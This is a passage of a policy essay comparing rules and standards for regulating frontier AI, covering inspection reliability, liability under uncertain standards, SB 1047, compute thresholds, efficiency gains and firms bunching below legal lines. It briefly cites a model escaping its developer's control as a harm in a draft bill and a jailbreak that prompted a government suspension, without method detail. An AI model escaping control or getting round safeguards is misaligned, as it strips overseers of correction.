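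John and Valerie Braithwaite expected Australia's nursing home standards to be unreliable, and were embarrassed by them when they spoke to American regulators. To test the standards, they sent an experienced nurse into each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit, and each rated every standard as met, requiring action or requiring urgent action before they compared results. The Braithwaites chose 50 homes, one of which refused. They favoured homes with problems because those gave the raters more chances to disagree.

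For "homelike environment", the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes before conferring and in 94 per cent afterwards. The total scores they gave each home had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency.

Earlier researchers had sent two teams to the same American homes, with much worse results.

| American study | Homes | Time between visits | Problems both teams cited |
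|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 1982 | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of all those cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 1985 | 13 | None | 58% of all those cited |
| Tennessee, 1987 | 21 | One day | 25% of those the first team cited |

Repairs between visits don't explain the low figures, because in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more problems in the homes than the first.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite blame the number of American rules. Nobody can keep a thousand requirements in mind, so inspectors looked for anything that seemed bad and then searched for a rule to cite. They marked the remaining rules as met, often without checking them. The food problems looked so serious to one team that it didn't have time to investigate them, so it rated every dietary requirement as met. A dietician who came two weeks later found many violations. Inspectors could also choose which of several overlapping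 rules to cite, and the choice might determine whether a home had a repeat violation. The long list therefore increased inspectors' discretion, which legislators had wanted it to reduce.

Australian nursing home inspectors could discuss the evidence on all 31 standards and had to explain each rating to the home's managers. The managers knew the standards well, since 93 per cent of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on them. When 410 directors rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92 per cent of the time on average.

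The researchers acknowledge that they compared each team with one nurse, not with a second team, and that they showed consistency only within each state. They suspected serious differences between states, based on their fieldwork.

The two countries' percentages also measure different things. Suppose two teams check the same 500 rules and each cites 20 violations, with only five in common. Each team has repeated just 25 per cent of the other's citations, as in Tennessee, but the two agree on 470 rules, or 94 per cent. This difference in measurement explains part of the gap between the countries. But easy passes do not fully explain the high Australian agreement, because fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 standards.

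Consistent judgments can also be inaccurate, because inspectors who all share the same mistaken idea of a homelike room will agree perfectly. The Braithwaites compare this to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives the same wrong measurement every time.

A compute threshold is one number, so the American inspectors' main difficulty would not arise. Nothing in the study suggests that 190 patrolmen would agree more often on whether a car's speed was reasonable than on whether it was over 65. The study does give reason for caution about the duties that apply to a developer above the threshold. A law that prescribed hundreds of separate safety tests could be enforced less consistently than one with a few broad duties and evaluators who had trained together. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could afford that training.

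### Too much care or too little

A company that can't predict how a court will apply a standard still has to decide how careful to be. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) analyses that decision. An earlier version, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), sets out the mathematics.

A company chooses a level of risk, x. It gains B(x) from running that risk, and other people suffer an expected harm of L(x). The best level for society, x*, is where a little more risk would add as much harm as benefit, so B′(x*) = L′(x*). If a court decides that the company took too much risk, the company pays for all the harm. Let F(x) be the probability of that decision. The company's expected gain is then B(x) − F(x)L(x), and at x* a little more risk changes it by:

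[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

Under a standard, a company can't be sure whether a court will hold it liable. It may escape liability and pay nothing for the extra harm it causes, which tempts it to take too little care. But taking more risk also makes it more likely to lose in court and pay for all the harm, which encourages it to take too much care. Which effect is stronger depends on how the probability of liability changes with the company's behaviour.

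In this invented example, a developer can spend $2 million, $3 million or $4 million on safety. The last three columns show the total cost of each choice, including expected damages. With a clear standard, the court requires $3 million. A fairly predictable court would find the developer liable with a probability of 90 per cent if it spent $2 million, 50 per cent if it spent $3 million and 10 per cent if it spent $4 million. With an unpredictable court, those probabilities would be 52, 50 and 48 per cent.

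| Spending | Expected harm | Spending plus harm | Cost with a clear standard | Cost with a fairly predictable court | Cost with an unpredictable court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $6 million | $8 million | $8 million | $7.4 million | $5.12 million |
| $3 million | $4.5 million | $7.5 million | $3 million | $5.25 million | $5.25 million |
| $4 million | $4 million | $8 million | $4 million | $4.4 million | $5.92 million |

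A developer facing the clear standard spends $3 million, the best amount for society. With the fairly predictable court, it spends $4 million because the last million greatly reduces its chance of losing. With the unpredictable court, it spends only $2 million because more care would hardly affect the verdict.

Courts can correct either mistake by changing the size of the penalty. In this example, the developer would choose $3 million if the fairly predictable court halved its damages or the unpredictable court doubled them. Calfee and Craswell show that the traditional advice, to raise penalties whenever offenders might escape, can make excessive caution worse. They also consider courts that charge only for the harm beyond what a careful company would have caused. A slight violation then costs very little, so uncertainty leads companies to take too little care, never too much.

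The model assumes that companies can pay for the harm they cause. If an AI disaster caused $100 billion in damage and the developer had only $10 billion, it would never pay the other $90 billion, so it would tend to take too little care under almost any standard.

Uncertainty also harms companies. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept stricter rules if the rules are clear. *Probabilistic Compliance*, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that clearer law tends to make companies' legal positions more compliant. It adds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, which a regulator can counter by clarifying the law.

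These predictions are about companies that calculate. *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (Boussalis, Feldman and Smith, 2018) reports how people behaved when asked to edit a document. The researchers tested eight combinations of conditions, varying how specific the instructions were, whether anyone monitored the work and whether the instructions appealed to good faith. They expected specific instructions with monitoring to improve compliance but damage performance and trust. Specific instructions improved performance compared with a vague standard, though the published summary limits this finding to tasks, such as editing, where people need information and guidance.

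Editing a document is very different from securing a frontier model, and the participants had little at stake. Still, the condition about guidance is useful. A startup that has never written a safety framework may well do better with detailed instructions. The leading laboratories often know more about their models than the regulator does, so they have less to learn from its instructions.

### "Reasonable care" and the route to rules

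California came close to applying a standard of care to AI developers. The final text of SB 1047 used numerical thresholds to decide which models it covered, and required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators softened this to reasonable care in August 2024.

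The bill listed four considerations for judging a developer's care: the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Like Montana's list of brakes and road widths, this list didn't specify how much each consideration counted.

Still, a developer could have worked out what the law required more easily than Stanko could. It could have spent several months reading its rivals' protocols, hiring experts and recording its reasons, while a driver has only a few seconds to choose a safe speed. Courts would also have had some experience with similar questions, because ordinary negligence law already expects companies to take reasonable care. But Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court ever applied the duty to an AI developer. He objected mainly to the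 coverage test, so the veto is poor evidence against the standard.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad duties, which they call principles, and making them more specific over time. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Schuett and colleagues think a few requirements could be rules from the start.

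Schuett and colleagues argue that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. Detailed rules written now might lock in a bad practice or encourage developers to tick boxes. They think developers are in the best position to invent better practices but can't be trusted to act in the public interest unsupervised. They therefore want regulators and outside experts to watch closely how developers carry out their broad duties, and governments to urgently recruit more expertise.

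Suppose a law first requires "adequate" testing of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and three developers use three different tests. After two years, the regulator finds that one test repeatedly reveals problems that the others miss, and makes that test compulsory. The standard let the regulator learn which test worked best before writing a rule, but testing was uneven for those two years.

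Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this plan and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. One is that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, but the case of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that they can be poor at assessing companies too. Another is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. This is plausible for a company with billions of dollars, and a numerical test for which companies the law covers would spare small ones the uncertainty.

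The plan also depends on somebody managing the change from standards to specific rules. Montana used its speed standard for about 22 years, and the legislature set a numerical limit only after the court struck the standard down. American nursing-home law instead became too detailed. Homes complained of inconsistent ratings, consumer groups wanted requirements they could enforce, and legislators distrusted the inspectors, so all three asked for more detail. Regulators split one broad standard into two, later split each of those into three, and kept going until there were more than 500. An AI regulator that followed Schuett and colleagues' advice would need to delete old requirements as well as add new ones.

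### A forecast with numbers in it

Some provisions contain precise numbers but still work as standards. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

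TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently isn't a problem. This is the familiar complaint that a threshold could be slightly higher or lower, and it is weak here because nobody can forecast a disaster to the nearest million dollars. It is harder to decide how likely the disaster has to be before a model is blocked.

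Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2 per cent chance each month of enabling a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Over a year the chance is about 22 per cent. One judge might call that risk imminent, while another might look only at the next month and disagree. A second group of evaluators could study the same model and estimate the chance at 0.1 per cent a month, or about 1 per cent over a year. Neither the $1 billion figure nor the figure of 50 casualties helps the judge choose between the two estimates. A year without an attack wouldn't show which group was right either, because that is the likely outcome even if the risk is 22 per cent.

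The same numbers would work as a rule if the law applied them to past events. A duty to report any accident that had killed or seriously injured more than 50 people would require little more than a count. Anthropic's compute line is similar, because it depends mostly on adding up operations. The blocking test requires someone to judge a future event, so it is a standard with a high minimum for the size of the harm.

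That minimum limits the judge. The government couldn't block a model to prevent a $200 million fraud, however likely the fraud was. For harms that meet the minimum, the draft relies on procedure to control the judgment. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would have to convince a federal court in Washington, D.C., before it could block the model. No other agency could suspend the model.

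Critics quoted by Stanciuc say that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They also object that evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the court would get poor evidence when it most needed good evidence. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, which covers the state laws that the draft would override.

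### The Commerce Department's letter

The Commerce Department had already restricted access to AI models without such a test. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

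Anthropic said that the letter cited national security but gave no specific details. The company understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. That someone was Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases.

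The department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. Frenkel and Swanson reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that he reserved the right to reconsider.

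In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Ghaffary and Eastland note in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that it raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all.

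Montana's drivers at least knew which conditions an officer would consider, and Stanko could question Breidenbach about them in front of a jury. Anthropic had no published test to meet before the release and got no detailed explanation afterwards. It would also have had trouble demanding reasons like those the FCC had to give for its percentages, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agencies. The order contained no number to call arbitrary, but it was more open than any compute threshold to the complaint that nobody had given reasons.

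The order did let the government act quickly. The suspected weakness came to light after Fable's release, and counting training operations would not have revealed it. Officials may also have known something they couldn't safely publish, and most of the public evidence that the jailbreak was harmless comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in that conclusion. A government that could act only on compute thresholds would have had to leave the model available even if the danger was real.

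Under Anthropic's later draft, the department would have needed to persuade a judge that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. If the flaws were as minor as Anthropic says, the department would probably have lost. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would not have needed to go to a judge first, but its written finding would have given Anthropic a stated reason to dispute.

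## How compute compares with age, speed and firm size as a proxy

Lawmakers who prefer a number to an official's judgment still have to choose what to measure. Other laws use age, speed and firm size, and comparing compute with these shows how good a proxy it is.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, recommends starting from the law's purpose when choosing a threshold. A law that aims to spare startups can use headcount or revenue, one that aims to prevent misuse can use capability test results, and one concerned with large-scale disruption can use the number of people affected. The report also recommends considering how early anyone can know the quantity used, whether people agree on how to measure it and whether outsiders can check it.

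A proxy also has to keep working after the law passes. It works less well if changes in technology or prices alter what the number indicates, or if people can change the number without changing what the law is meant to address.

| Proxy | Fit with the purpose | Ease of measurement | Stability over time | Difficulty of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, for maturity | Good on average, loose for individuals | A birth certificate, years in advance | Very stable | Hard without false papers |
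| Speed, for danger on the road | Strong and well measured | A radar gun, on the spot | Changes slowly with cars and roads | Slowing down serves the law's purpose |
| Headcount, assets or revenue, for capacity or risk | Fair for capacity, often poor for risk | Payrolls and accounts | Money loses value unless the law indexes it | Companies can use contractors or split up |
| Training compute, for dangerous capability | Fair for capability, unmeasured for harm | Developers can estimate it before training | Can change severalfold in a year | Cutting compute usually weakens a model, with exceptions |

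### Age, speed and size

Age predicts maturity much better for a population than for an individual. In 2019 the psychologist Grace Icenogle and her colleagues published tests of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Logical thinking reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint in emotional or exciting situations didn't until after 18. They argued that the law could reasonably use a lower age where logical thinking matters most and a higher one where self-restraint does.

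For *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, researchers tested 141 children three times between the ages of 11 and 18. They could estimate a child's age to within about ten months from tests of self-control, risk-taking and emotional processing. The correlation was 0.71, so age and the test results shared about half of their variation. Age would be a much weaker predictor of the results among applicants who are all close to 16.

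Licensing drivers by a bone scan instead of by age might give early licences to some of the riskiest drivers. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* reports that, among adolescents of the same age, those with more mature skeletons had better working memory and thought faster. But the maturity-index researchers found that boys in advanced puberty had weaker self-control and took more risks than others of their age.

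The evidence for speed is stronger. Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, combined studies of what happens to crashes when the average speed of traffic changes. His power model relates the two:

fatal crashes after ÷ fatal crashes before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)^k

In 2009 Elvik estimated k at 4.1 for rural roads and motorways, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 5.3. If average speed rises from 65 to 70 miles per hour, the model predicts about 35 per cent more fatal crashes, or between 24 and 48 per cent across that interval. These figures are for traffic as a whole, and almost every driver who does 70 still arrives safely.

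Elvik could estimate k because crashes kill many people every year. Nobody can yet estimate a similar figure for compute and catastrophic harm, because there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Researchers can compare compute with a model's test scores, but they have to argue separately that higher scores bring more danger.

Firm size is a reasonable guide to whether a company can cope with paperwork. For example, American safety regulators partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Size is a much worse guide to how many people a company can affect. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. The $250 billion asset threshold that left out Silicon Valley Bank had a similar weakness.

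*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic size tests for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look small by headcount, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that a small company can build an influential model. A headcount test could miss all four and cover a huge retailer that was only experimenting with AI. Compute is a better proxy than headcount for identifying companies that build powerful models.

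### The case for compute and the case against it

The main arguments about compute as a proxy date from 2024. Heim and Koessler defended its use mainly by citing scaling laws, the measured tendency of models to make fewer errors as training compute increases.

Compute is related to risk only through error rates and capabilities, and a chain of fairly strong correlations can produce a weak one. Suppose the correlations between compute and error, error and capability, and capability and risk are each 0.8, ignoring sign. If nothing else connects them, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk.

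Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. At the time, she headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on her essay, asked lawmakers to consider thresholds that change over time and clearer instructions for counting operations.

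Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (or weights), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best score on a public leaderboard rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. She credits better data and training methods.

However, training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama-3 8B. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama was the better model, so compute still ranks the two in the wrong order. But Falcon took only about five times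 as much compute, although it had about 22 times as many parameters.

Hooker also points out that a developer can make a model safer without changing its compute much. A compute threshold treats two models alike if they take the same number of operations, even if only one has had safety training. She prefers an index that combines several measures of performance, with a threshold set at a percentile of the models released that year.

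Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for. They recommend using compute only to decide which models need tests, so safety training can still count in a model's favour when the developer runs those tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise treats compute and capability thresholds as serving different purposes, because compute is further removed from risk but relatively easy to measure.

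Both sides therefore accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against using compute to rank models by danger, but a weaker one against using it as a first filter, unless dangerous models often fall below the threshold. Llama-3 8B isn't evidence that they do, because the older model it beat was also trained with well below 10^25 FLOP.

### The evidence since 2024

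Transformer defended thresholds partly by claiming that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern in August 2025. It was better than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which follows a model's long first training run on text and other data. Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again.

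GPT-5 is a single exception and doesn't disprove the correlation between compute and capability, but it was the flagship model of a leading company. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Heim and Koessler had predicted that post-training would improve models, but not enough to make up for whole generations of growth in compute. GPT-5 doesn't clearly refute them, because the gap in compute was probably much less than a factor of a hundred, but it shows that ranking neighbouring models by compute can put them in the wrong order.

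The growth of post-training has also dated one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, the first training run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and 14 per cent in one of the largest cases they knew of. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for each, the model is below 10^26 by Heim and Koessler's count but above it by California's, which includes both.

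Users can also improve a model's answers by using more compute after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including asking a model to reason step by step or to try a problem many times. A model that solves a problem on 10 per cent of its attempts has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the user can recognise the right answer, the extra attempts make the model far more useful, for good or ill, without any change in its training compute.

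In *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson compared compute with test scores for 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Away from the frontier, better techniques greatly reduced the compute needed for a given score, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

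These results suggest that compute is good at separating the leading models from the rest but much worse at distinguishing among the rest. The evidence therefore supports a threshold just below the frontier better than one far below it. If leading models now take about 10^27 operations, as Sacks says, the results are evidence against using 10^25 to measure relative capability. They are not evidence against using it to measure danger, because the study covered only general performance.

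*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, argues that laws based on FLOP will always be both overinclusive and underinclusive. It cites designs that need less computation, such as "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each input. Another example is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that matched comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

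Compute, like age and speed, is both overinclusive and underinclusive as a proxy. The efficient designs are a better argument against compute thresholds, because they show that a number chosen for one generation of models may not suit the next. Even so, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want to keep some kind of bright line, because they think a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

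### Measuring it in time

An officer can measure a car's speed in seconds, and a licensing office can read a date of birth. Compute takes more work to measure, but a developer can estimate it in two separate ways. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is 6 × 10^25 operations. The developer can also calculate the total from the hardware. If 20,000 chips run for 100 days and each performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is 6.9 × 10^25. The two estimates differ by about 15 per cent, and both are clearly below 10^26.

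A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. Heim and Koessler note that companies already plan their compute carefully because large runs are expensive. A company that knows it will cross the threshold can protect the model from theft during training. By contrast, nobody can fully test a model's capabilities until it exists, or count its users until after release. As the California working group observed, a government can hardly require a developer to handle training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after release that the law applies.

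Hooker's percentile threshold has this problem too. If the law covered the top 5 per cent of models released in a year, a developer would have to guess what its rivals would release, and might not know whether its own model was covered until the year ended.

Compute is harder to count for unusual systems. Hooker asks how to treat those that combine separately trained models. If a company trains two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and averages their answers, it could report 6 × 10^25 for the larger model or 1.2 × 10^26 for the system. Only the second figure crosses the American threshold. A law can settle this by defining what developers must count, much as tax law defines income.

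A developer's compute total is harder for outsiders to check. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud providers could verify it without seeing the developer's data or the model's design. That works less well when the developer owns its data centres, because no independent supplier has the records. The regulator may then have to rely on the developer's own count, whereas police can measure a car's speed themselves.

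New York City required bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but left employers considerable room to decide whether their tools qualified. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found that only 18 had posted an audit. A numerical threshold gives companies less room to argue that a law doesn't cover them, but regulators still need a way to catch false reports.

### How quickly the number goes out of date

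An age limit can stay the same for decades because each generation matures at about the same rate. The danger of a given speed changes a little as cars and roads improve. Compute is a much less stable proxy because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to laws based on compute.

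If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years. The table shows this decline for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
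| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

At the middle rate, in about two years and one month a developer could reproduce a model that is now at the American threshold while staying below even the European one. At the fastest rate, this would be possible in less than 16 months.

These rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95 per cent interval ran from five to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Some later estimates are close to six times a year.

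A single rate of efficiency improvement may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important improvements save far more compute in large models than in small ones, and concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. A rate measured at the frontier may therefore exaggerate how soon a small laboratory could build a dangerous model.

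Developers are spending more on training even as efficiency improves, so more models cross any fixed threshold. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would divide their training compute between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models above each threshold, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

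| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the actual counts all fell within its 90 per cent intervals. Their data cover only notable models, so the medians are probably somewhat too low. But not every model in the count would fall under a given law, since some developers release their models only in other countries.

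A compute threshold can become too high for some models and too low for others at the same time. Suppose 10^26 operations is the right threshold today for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2028, an efficient developer might build an equally dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover it. The law might also cover a video generator that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and can't help with biology, and any threshold low enough to cover the first model would also cover this one.

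The growing number of covered models doesn't by itself show that a threshold has become too low. If 81 models pass 10^26 by the end of 2028 and all are dangerous, the law should cover all 81, and the regulator would need more staff. The threshold becomes overinclusive if many of those models are harmless, or if the law's purpose is to watch only the leading models.

Heim and Koessler say regulators might lower a threshold as efficiency improves. Regulators might also raise it if tests show that the covered models are safe, if society gets better at defending itself, or if small companies and universities begin to cross it. Raising a threshold to spare small companies and universities the cost of compliance means accepting more risk.

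Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the training compute of the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 new models would be within a factor of ten of the largest one each year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that steady number. But the threshold would rise as the largest models grew, so this design suits a law aimed at the most advanced models better than one aimed at a fixed level of danger.

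### Indexing dollars and indexing compute

Money thresholds also go out of date, and legislators have long dealt with this by requiring regular adjustments. American companies, for example, must notify the government before large mergers. The basic threshold for notification was $50 million when Congress revised the law in 2000, and since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted it every year in line with the size of the economy. By 2026 it was $133.9 million.

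Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the US Treasury. The Treasury set that threshold in the early 1970s and left it unchanged for more than 50 years, while prices rose more than sevenfold. The rule came to cover ordinary purchases such as a used car, and banks now file about 20 million reports a year.

If efficiency triples each year, the capability that a compute threshold represents changes as much in two years as the value of $10,000 did in those five decades. The effect is the opposite, because inflation brought more and more ordinary transactions under the cash rule, while efficiency gains let increasingly capable models stay below a compute threshold. Anthropic's framework indexes its dollar figures but not its compute figure, so it adjusts only the figures whose meaning changes more slowly.

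The government can index dollar thresholds because it publishes reliable measures of prices and output, but it has no such measure of AI training efficiency. If a formula lowered the 10^26 threshold automatically, the result would depend heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. After five years, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^24 if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, 4 × 10^23 at a factor of three and 1 × 10^22 at a factor of six. Having an official review the threshold against evidence about real models is therefore safer than adjusting it by formula.

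Replacing compute with training cost would make the threshold go out of date even faster. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and that the compute available per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years. If efficiency also improves threefold each year, an equally capable model would cost about $4 million after two years. SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have had this problem.

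### Changing the number without changing the danger

A driver who brakes for a speed camera still slows down, which is the purpose of the law. But a company that replaces employees with contractors to stay under a headcount limit reduces its official headcount without becoming any smaller in practice.

Heim and Koessler think compute is more like speed. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, which should also be less dangerous. By contrast, they say, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

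Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", weakens this argument. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but takes fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The EU's AI Act allows other ways of identifying such a model, including benchmarks. As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from those above its threshold, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

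Developers would try to use less compute even without a law, because compute is expensive. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* notes that startups, universities and Chinese companies often can't get enough chips, so they have an obvious reason to use them efficiently, and argues that thresholds add another. A regulator who finds a model at 9 × 10^25 operations can't tell from the number whether its developer was avoiding the law or saving money.

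## How firms adjust to a known line

A regulator with thousands of cases instead of one model could compare the number of cases just below a line with the number expected if the line didn't exist. Economists call a surplus on the favourable side of a line "bunching" and have measured it among taxpayers and employers.

One drawback of a predictable threshold is that firms can bunch just below it. An employer who knows that new duties begin at 50 workers can stop hiring at 49, and a developer who knows that they begin at 10^26 operations can plan a slightly smaller training run. Montana's drivers couldn't stay just under the limit when it was "reasonable and prudent", because nobody knew exactly what speed that was.

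### How economists measure it

A researcher counts the firms at each size, leaves out those close to the line and fits a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the gap gives an estimate of how many firms would have been there without the line. The figures here are invented, for a law that applies to firms with 50 or more employees.

| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Firms observed | Difference |
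|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 105 | 110 | +5 |
| 48 | 102 | 125 | +23 |
| 49 | 100 | 200 | +100 |
| 50 | 97 | 40 | −57 |
| 51 | 95 | 50 | −45 |
| 52 | 92 | 66 | −26 |

There are 128 more firms than expected below the line and 128 fewer above it, which suggests that 128 firms stopped short. Dividing this surplus by 97, the number of firms expected at each size near the line, gives an average response of about 1.3 employees. The more a firm would pay to avoid the duties, the more workers it will give up and the larger the surplus will be.

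The method assumes that the numbers would follow a smooth curve if the law had no line. Round numbers can break this assumption, because people often report an income of 500,000 rather than 498,317 even when the difference has no consequences. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the surplus at round numbers with no legal significance.

### Taxpayers in America and Pakistan

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for bunching at kinks in the American income tax, where only the rate on further income changes. The Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers, grows by 40 cents per dollar earned for a parent of two until it reaches a maximum. Saez found clear bunching at the kink where the credit stops growing, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where people start to owe tax, and none at other kinks.

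Employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority, while self-employed people report their own incomes. Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the bunching at the credit. Many of the taxpayers who bunched there may therefore have changed what they reported rather than how much they worked.

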